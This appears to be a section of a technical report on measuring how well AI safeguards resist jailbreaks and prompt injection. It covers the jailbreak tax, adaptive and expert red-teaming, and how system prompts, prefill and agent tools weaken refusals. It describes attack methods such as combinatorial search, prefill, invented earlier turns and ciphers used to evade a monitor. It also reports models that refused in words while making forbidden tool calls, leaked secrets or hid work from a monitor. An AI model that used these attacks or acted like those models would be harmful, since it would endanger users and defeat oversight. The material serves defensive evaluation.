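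Balancing by verdict can also distort both error rates. Among the 400 balanced answers, 188 of the 194 flagged ones (97%) were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones (28%). The false-negative rate also depends on how many answers were flagged and unflagged before the balancing. Suppose the graders had originally flagged 200 of 1,000 answers. About 194 of the flagged answers and 225 of the 800 unflagged ones would be real successes, so the graders would have missed 54% of all successes. If they had flagged 750 of the 1,000, the same percentages would give a miss rate of only 9%.

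Based on the second case, a jailbreak measured at 75% would have about 797 real successes in 1,000 answers, a true rate of about 80% instead of 98%. This estimate assumes that the jailbreak's unflagged answers contain as many hidden successes as those in the sample, which may be wrong. Both calculations suggest that the measured rate is too low, but by different amounts. An evaluator can get a better estimate by having people label a random sample of answers from each jailbreak that scores near the threshold.

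### Whether the harmful answers are any good

The human labels don't show whether the instructions would work. FAR.AI's labellers were not subject experts, and for technical requests they judged only whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, so a confident answer with the wrong quantities could pass. Checking accuracy requires scarce expertise, and it still doesn't show whether the same model would have given a better answer without the jailbreak.

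Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, either by instructing them to in the system prompt or by training them to. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs, which triggered the refusals it already had. They then jailbroke each model and checked its answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

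> jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% after a jailbreak has a jailbreak tax of 50%. The calculation excludes questions that the jailbroken model still refused, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the attack's success rate.

Across eight attacks, the tax (the loss of accuracy) ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt tended to reduce accuracy the most. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it little, as did retraining the model to answer. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answer would be. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but the loss of accuracy in the experiment reached 26%. Among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the tax was no lower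 for the larger models.

The models in that study date from 2024. Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, repeated the measurement on newer Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same for the model without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

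The two studies disagree about whether stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken, and the attacks may explain why. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, the attacker writes the question in a code or cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't. Most of the attacks in the earlier study did not use ciphers, so better decoding would not have helped with them. If a rewritten prompt has lost or confused part of the question, a larger model may do no better than a smaller one.

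The losses behind the 7.7% average were also uneven. On four of the five question sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within about five percentage points of its normal result. On the fifth, which involves planning multi-step DNA cloning, its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Zhu and colleagues saw larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning, though they call this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five sets.

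The average accuracy lost across 28 jailbreaks also matters less to an attacker than the accuracy lost with the best one that gets through. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest, an automated attack, got past them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. The conclusion makes it harder for their employer to argue that its models are safe, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

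Timm and colleagues cite this work to explain why they did not measure accuracy, and they describe the tax as disappearing in more capable models. This overstates the evidence, because Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a loss of about a quarter on cloning questions is not negligible. Nobody has tested whether jailbroken answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 are as good as those models' normal ones.

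How much jailbreaks reduce performance on longer tasks is even less certain. Zhu and colleagues ran nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as it carried out biology research with tools, and its scores fell by an average of 40%. The model was supposed to work in cipher throughout to hide from a monitor, but it kept slipping back into plain text. The jailbreaks had also been designed for single questions, and an attacker who adapted them to long tasks might lose much less performance. The 40% drop is therefore a poor basis for claiming that jailbroken agents are harmless.

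An evaluator can measure the jailbreak tax for the model and jailbreak under test by using the same attack on harmless questions of similar difficulty. The evaluator should report the result alongside the bypass rate, without multiplying the two. If a jailbreak gets answers to 60 of 100 requests and reduces accuracy by 10%, reporting a bypass rate of 54% would count wrong answers as requests the safeguards blocked. The safeguards failed on all 60, and an attacker who gets a wrong answer can ask again.

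## Testing with prompts that adapt to the safeguard

With the requests and graders in place, the evaluator looks for inputs that get harmful answers. The table lists five ways to search, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Search | What it costs the evaluator | What it shows if nothing works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | Little more than the fees for querying the model | The safeguard blocks these prompts |
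| Random combinations of known techniques | Work to collect the techniques, then tens of thousands of automated attempts | Working combinations are rare within that collection |
| Combinations chosen by an expert | The same, plus some of an experienced tester's time | Techniques that usually work on other models fail here in their standard form |
| Automated search that learns from the replies | An attacker model, many attempts per request, and people to check apparent successes | This search found no way through on this budget |
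| Skilled people with time | Days or weeks of scarce expert work | People with this skill and access found nothing in the hours they had |

The choice of search matters most when nothing works, because the developer may then cite the result as evidence of safety.

### Fixed prompts go stale between models

A list of known attacks can fail on a new model even if the developer has never seen the list. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved 62 sequences of inputs that had each beaten Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and replayed every sequence three times against all three models. The sequences beat the model they had originally beaten in 67% of trials and a different model in 12%. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

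On these figures, an evaluator who tries each known attack only once will miss about a third of the attacks that can work, so each attack needs several tries. The experiment covered prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user) and leaks of private data. Jailbreaks may transfer between models at a different rate.

### Combining known techniques

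FAR.AI's July 2026 search used combinations of jailbreak techniques rather than finished prompts. Each combination starts with one of 23 ways of framing the request. It may add extras such as a persona or a claim of authority, at most one encoding or other format change, and a scripted follow-up. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 combinations by choosing the additions at random. One experienced red-teamer specified another 500, choosing techniques that tend to work. The red-teamer did not tailor these to a particular model or domain, so an attacker who did would probably find more successful jailbreaks.

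Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI avoided most of these by filtering the combinations in three stages. It first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, or 60,000 attempts per model, and kept those that worked on at least half of a domain's requests. It then tried those on 24 new requests from the same domain and again kept the ones that worked on at least half. Finally, it tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

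The second stage needs new requests because weak combinations can pass the first by luck. If 1,000 combinations each work on 30% of requests, about 194 will succeed on at least 4 of the first 8. Many of those would pass again on the same 8 requests, because they happen to work on those particular requests, but only about 6 of the 194 would pass on 24 new ones. The funnel also removes few of the jailbreaks it is meant to find. A combination that the graders would pass on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of getting through both early stages.

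The 72 requests in the last stage include the 32 from the earlier stages, so good luck in those stages can still inflate the final score. An evaluator who wants an unbiased success rate should calculate it from the other 40.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
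| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A combination appears in the table if it was universal in at least one of the five domains. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones met this criterion. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations and 46% of the expert ones did. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI.

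The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more effectively. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the success rates of the random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search is therefore a simple way to find domains a developer has neglected, but it can greatly understate how easily an experienced attacker would get through. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that their developers had protected biology better than the other domains.

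Testing 1,000 random combinations found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If 0.3% of all valid combinations were universal jailbreaks for one of these models, a sample of that size would contain at least one about 95% of the time. The true share, as measured by FAR.AI's graders, is therefore probably below 0.3%. But the techniques form more than 100 million valid combinations, so a share just under 0.3% could still mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures do not allow a similar calculation, because the expert did not choose those attempts at random.

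Timm and colleagues mention two recent papers on the adaptive attacks that their study leaves out. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for attacks on models that the attacker can query but not inspect. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a whole pipeline of safeguards instead of the model alone.

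### How much an attacker gains by learning

In the main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries*, one model attacked another in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per contest. After each failed round, the attacker saw the defender's reply and wrote a new input. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, which made nine pairings. Each pairing ran five contests per scenario, for a total of 945.

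If Jain and colleagues had scored only the first round, they would have found an attack success rate of 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the rounds ran out. Their abstract for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference gives somewhat higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same first-round rates of 0% to 1%.

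An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more often than one with a single attempt, even without learning anything along the way. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts, the team took three scenarios and gave every attacker 15 attempts. Some attackers had a record of their earlier attempts and the replies, while others started from nothing each time. The attackers with a record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without one won none. At least in these scenarios, the attackers succeeded because they learned from the replies. An evaluator who sends the same prompt 15 times, or 15 unrelated prompts, could miss attacks that depend on this learning.

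The defender's memory, by contrast, makes attacks less successful. In another set of contests, attackers won 57% of the time when each attempt opened a new conversation and 31% when the defender could see the earlier attempts. Telling the attacker to make use of the continuing dialogue lowered the rate further, to 15%. Most real users can open a new conversation at any time, so the evaluator should let attackers do the same by default and test long conversations separately.

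If an automated search finds no successful attacks, the attacker may simply have been weak. In an open competition that the same team ran, entrants wrote their own attack software around a single open-weight model, and success rates differed by 23 percentage points between the best and the worst. Using several attacker models also helps. The three models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though they had three times as many contests. Attacker models can refuse to write certain attacks, in which case the test measures the attacker's safeguards as well as the target's.

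Overall rates can also hide serious weaknesses. Opus had the lowest overall rate of the three defenders but leaked a protected password in 9 of 15 contests in one scenario, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each leaked it once. When the team repeated the scenario with 60 contests per defender, Opus lost 30, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. In another scenario, Gemini accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score in 26 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. If the budget allows only a few attempts per scenario, the evaluator should at least repeat the scenarios in which a defender looks unusually weak.

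### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* had only 15 attempts and used the same method against every defender. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers much larger budgets and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each of 12 published defences.

Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text.

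The remaining two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the instructions for those calls probably came from the untrusted material.

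The attacks came from four families:

- Gradient-based search uses the model's internal values to work out which changes to the text would help. It needs access to the weights, and Nasr and colleagues still consider it unreliable for language models.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model proposes an input, receives a score for the result and gradually learns to write better ones.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising inputs, and a language model rewrites them using feedback from earlier attempts. It does not need the target's weights.
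- Human red-teaming relies on people to do the same job by trial and error.

Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed mainly against jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past RPO on 98% of harmful requests and Circuit Breakers on 100%, while gradient-based search reached 96% on RPO. The team tested the other ten defences with prompt injections. StruQ failed in every case, and MetaSecAlign, which had a reported attack success rate of 2%, failed in 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

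For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues compared a standard fixed attack with evolutionary search on the same tasks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when each defence protected one of two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
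| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who used it to test any of these defences on that model could have reported a perfect score that the defence did nothing to produce. Adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. It also showed that some defences helped. Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini, but made almost no difference on Gemini.

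PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength probably came from blocking harmless material.

Most successful searches were short. Each could use up to 800 queries, but the median number needed for a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Attackers succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, search got past the MELON defence 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% when the attacker had MELON's paper and code.

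Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. By their standard, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of processors. This is a fair way to judge a researcher's claim to have solved the problem. But a developer whose claim covers only attackers with $2,000 to spend also needs to know how much computing power each successful search used. The low query counts suggest that a modest budget would often have been enough to break these defences.

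Automated attackers also exploit scoring mistakes. In the StruQ experiment, the attacker had to make the model print a target phrase, and it found that repeating a string many times earned a high score without revealing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The graders in FAR.AI's study would have the same problem, because they wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless answers. If 800 attempts all failed, graders with that error rate would still mark about 18 as successes, and a search that learns from its scores would then produce more inputs like those 18.

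### What people add to automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants wrote prompt injections for 40 challenges, watched the agent reason and use its tools, and revised their attempts. They did not know whether a defence was running. Both people and evolutionary search attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

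The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A good automated attacker may therefore outperform a competent tester working alone, but an evaluator who can use both should do so, because people broke the scenarios that the search could not.

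The share of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked, compared with 9.3% for the same task with no defence. This is probably because different people attempted the two challenges, or because some contestants reused prompts that had already worked, since a filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Many contestants were also beginners, and their failures are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker would achieve. It is more informative to measure whether anyone succeeded and how much work it took.

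Developers can turn attack strategies that people discover into automated tests. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI converted strategies from its own red-teaming into simulated attackers that probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation. The test leaves out the classifiers that surround the model in the product, and OpenAI treats the results as only a rough guide. The test is much cheaper to rerun than human testing, but it can only use strategies that someone has already found.

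### Expert attacks on the models that passed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested two of the models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. One was GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that expert red-teamers developed the jailbreak and that it also worked when the model carried out multi-step tasks.

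FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, after OpenAI had updated the safeguards in response to AISI's attack. Those updates may partly explain FAR.AI's null result, though AISI could not confirm that they worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Another possible reason is that FAR.AI used fixed combinations of attacks, while AISI's experts could keep revising theirs for six hours.

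AISI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds before its launch in July, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact. By the time FAR.AI tested the model in the week after launch, OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks.

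The testers had more information than an ordinary customer would. They saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors answers, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Without this information, the same people would probably have needed longer to find a jailbreak, though nobody has measured how much longer. But the extra information mainly helps with finding a jailbreak, so an attacker with ordinary access could still use one that somebody else had found, unless it depended on a special feature of the test system.

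OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If an hour cost $1, that would be $700,000. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% without the jailbreak. It completed 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections.

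The 10.0% may look low for a universal jailbreak because a long task requires the attack to get past the safeguards many times. A jailbreak that evades detection on 98% of steps has only about a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps, if the steps are independent. This probably understates real attackers' chances, since they may be able to retry a blocked step.

AISI's experts appear to have achieved more in hours than this very large automated search, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI does not give a CyberGym success rate for AISI's jailbreaks and the safeguards changed between rounds. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model from 3 June, with access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

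### Reading the time to a jailbreak

AISI often measures robustness by how long its team needs to find a universal jailbreak, as in the rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team is working on better ones. The time varies a lot even between models of the same generation. In his December 2025 talk, he said the latest models from different developers took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

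The testers' progress also affects the figure. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve. If the team became more skilled between those two tests, the rise to seven hours understates how much the safeguards improved. But the team spent much of the seven hours inventing a new attack, and that attack might break another system with the same weakness in minutes. An evaluator should report the time spent inventing an attack separately from the time needed to adapt it to the next system.

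A few hours of expert work could still break a leading model in 2026. The drop from seven hours for biology in 2025 to six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026 does not show that safeguards got weaker, because the domains differed, the testers had another half-year of experience, and GPT-5.5 was a different product with different safeguards.

### Anthropic's classifiers after thousands of hours

People have tested Anthropic's filters for far longer than these few hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming on the original system. AISI also worked with Anthropic on the classifiers, and Davies says the two teams found and fixed a number of attacks together. Later testing still uncovered the two new kinds of attack that led Anthropic to redesign the system, both of which the earlier work had missed.

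For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues recruited human testers with the help of HackerOne, a company that organises outside hackers to look for security flaws. FAR.AI, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also attacked various versions of the system.

The new design had about half the older design's rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the counts (2 and 13) are too small to show a clear improvement. If serious vulnerabilities occur independently and at random, the 95% interval is about 1 to 32 per million queries for the new design and about 10 to 32 for the old one, so the new design may be several times better or no better. Queries from a human tester are also far from independent, because someone who finds a promising approach will send many variations of it. Counting distinct approaches and hours of work as well as queries would make the comparison more reliable.

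### Dividing up the testing budget

An evaluator with a limited budget should start with fixed prompts and combinations, which are cheap to run, because any success at that stage saves expert time. If these find nothing, the next step should be automated search, with most of the budget kept for human testers.

Several short automated runs may find more jailbreaks than a single long one. Nasr and colleagues saw most searches level off after 100 to 200 queries, and they expected separate restarts to help because results varied so much between runs. For example, if a run of 200 queries has a 40% chance of success, four independent runs have an 87% chance of at least one success. Using a different attacker model for some runs should make the runs less likely to fail in the same way. Before counting any success, the evaluator should have a person read the answers and should then try the attack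 on requests not used in the search.

The human testers should receive the automated tools and the results of every earlier search, including near misses. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling them how the defences work, since a safeguard that depends on secrecy may fail once the details leak. To learn how long an ordinary customer would need to get past the safeguard, evaluators can also give a second group only the access that customers have.

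The evaluator should reserve some expert time for after the developer's repairs, so that testers can change the reported attack and check whether the repair blocks the new versions too. When a known jailbreak's success rate drops from 10% to 0%, as it did for OpenAI, the developer has shown that it blocked that jailbreak, which is now one more fixed prompt. AISI expects further red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI has already blocked.

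## Varying the system prompt, the settings and the scaffold

A search for working prompts tests one configuration of a product, and a model with the same weights can behave very differently in another. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%.

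Whether a model refuses can depend on anything it reads, including earlier messages and tool descriptions. Products also differ in their filters. The table lists what an evaluator can vary.

| What varies | Why it may change refusal | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The model gives it extra weight, and it can urge caution or action | The developer in its own products; API customers in theirs |
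| Earlier turns | Past compliance, real or invented, can look like a precedent | Chat users by talking; API customers also by editing the record, within limits |
| Start of the answer | The model tends to continue an answer that has begun to comply | Holders of the weights; API customers if the developer allows it |
| Reasoning level | More reasoning gives the model more chance to notice an attack | API customers, and chat users if the product offers a choice |
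| Tools | Training has taught the model to act when it sees them | API customers; chat users only by switching built-in tools on or off |
| Filters | They can stop a harmful answer that the model has written | The developer; holders of the weights can leave them out |
| Agent loop | The original request may lose influence over many steps | The developer in its own agents; API customers in theirs |

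### The system prompt

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools in six fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls, often to retrieve protected data. Each model ran with a neutral system prompt, the same prompt plus a warning to check authorisation, and the same prompt plus encouragement to use tools. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. GPT-5.2 was safe in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with the warning and 16% with the encouragement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 74% to 95%.

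An attacker who writes the system prompt will leave the warning out, so for a claim about API customers, GPT-5.2's result without the warning (16%) is more relevant than its result with it (73%). The forbidden calls mostly involved personal and confidential data, so we can't use either figure to predict how the model would handle requests about pathogens.

A run can also count as safe because the model did nothing. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. When DeepSeek V3.2 was encouraged to use tools, its share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because it used them less. An evaluator should report how often the model acts and include harmless tasks to test whether it can still do its job.

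Developers sometimes address a model's weakness by changing the system prompt of one product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It largely dealt with both by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, while working on a training fix for later models. A company that builds on the API with its own system prompt does not automatically get that update. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt.

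The evaluator should also try system prompts that an attacker might write. Anthropic tests its models this way and found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. An evaluator who looks only at the overall result can therefore miss a decline in the configuration an attacker would choose.

### Earlier turns and the start of the answer

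A chat service keeps its own record of the conversation. Through an API, the customer's software usually sends the whole conversation with each new message, so it can rewrite or invent earlier turns. Timm and colleagues' jailbreak techniques include inventing turns in which the model complies. An evaluator can compare how the model behaves in a new conversation, a genuine long one and an edited one.

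Anthropic now restricts some of this editing. Its API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API rejects a request if the system prompt, tools or messages before a block have changed. Customers can instead choose to have the API remove the affected blocks and accept the edited conversation. The restriction is meant to prevent distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), so an evaluator would need to test it before counting it as a jailbreak defence.

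For some models, the restriction also depends on when the account was created. It covers every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Two testers using Opus 5.5, for example, could get different results because one has an older account, so the report should record when each test account was created.

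An attacker who can write the start of a model's answer has a stronger form of access. Each token the model writes depends on the text before it, so if the opening is compliant, the model has to contradict it to refuse. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that every recent open-weight model they tested was vulnerable to this attack. A claim about an open-weight model's safeguards has to cover this attack, because anyone who runs the model can use it.

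For a hosted model, the evaluator needs to check whether the API allows prefilling, in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once presented this as an ordinary way to control formatting. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, whose software connects to Claude through several cloud services. Anthropic still tests internally how vulnerable its models are to prefilling, and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6. A successful prefill attack in an internal test would not refute a claim about customers who can't prefill, but it would matter if the developer restored the option or somebody stole the weights.

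### Reasoning level

Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more room to notice the attack and a monitor has more reasoning to read. They therefore ran most of their models at high levels, but they screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level and planned to use a high level for any combination that passed. Most of the evidence that these two models resisted FAR.AI's jailbreaks thus comes from the medium level. The study doesn't show how any of the models would have done at a low level, which an attacker might choose if the service offers it.

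Noticing an attack also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 unsafe runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a keyword search classified the model's reasoning in 222 of them as recognising the risk before it went ahead. In one run, the model identified a jailbreak, decided not to bypass security, and then requested four production secrets, reasoning that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. The researchers did not measure the keyword search's error rate, so the exact share is uncertain. Evaluators should still test several reasoning levels instead of assuming that the highest is the safest.

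### Refusal in agents and in chat

FAR.AI used only direct chat calls, so its results don't show whether the models that resisted would also resist as agents. Studies of other models suggest that chat results poorly predict how a model behaves as an agent.

Early studies had already found large differences. Cartagena and Teixeira recount that AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, found leading models "surprisingly compliant". They also describe a browser agent built on the 2024 model GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people rewrote the prompts, although the model had refused the same requests in chat. Newer studies have tried to identify which part of the agent setting causes this change.

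In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models and changed the setting in steps. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat and 96% when the system prompt described it as an agent but offered no tools. When the relevant tools were visible, it refused only 40%, even though it was instructed to answer in ordinary prose. When told to carry out the request, it refused 10%. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rates in the same four settings were 94%, 94%, 85% and 78%.

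Seven of the eight models refused at least 89% of the requests in chat, but between 10% and 79% when told to act. A chat test alone would have made those seven look about equally safe. The researchers used no jailbreaks and turned reasoning off where possible, so the size of the drop may not apply to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model judged the chat answers while software checked for tool calls, and this difference in grading could account for part of the gap.

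Refusals in the tool setting were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model had refused both in chat and in the tool setting, then ran the same automated attack on each version with the same search budget. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack broke every refusal in the tool setting and none in chat.

The format of the tool descriptions may explain some of the drop. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. The researchers then added the parts of the agent setting one at a time and measured how well the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 in chat and 0.89 with a role description and instructions for using tools. It fell to 0.74 when they added the tool descriptions in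 their usual structured format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text brought it back to 0.89, while keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.78. Pan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to treat this format as a cue to act. An evaluator should therefore use the product's real tool descriptions, because a plain-text summary could make the model look safer than it is.

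Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar fall in the same model, from 0.95 to 0.81, but emphasise how much of the signal remained. They interpret this as the model still recognising harm but needing a stronger sign of it before refusing. Under either explanation, a probe trained on chat and used as a filter may miss more in an agent, so the evaluator should test it there as well.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the harmful requests that each of five open-weight models had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B. Because they left out requests that a model had already answered in chat, a low refusal rate there doesn't inflate the result. But the tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

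A safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it. The share fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. Command R's share is low partly because it often called no tool, even when the request was harmless. It used tools on only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and all of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe.

A grader that reads only the written answer will miss many of these failures. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times under the tool-encouraging prompt, but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. The evaluator should grade what the agent did, including calls that a filter later blocked, and record the written answer separately.

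### Many steps and many agents

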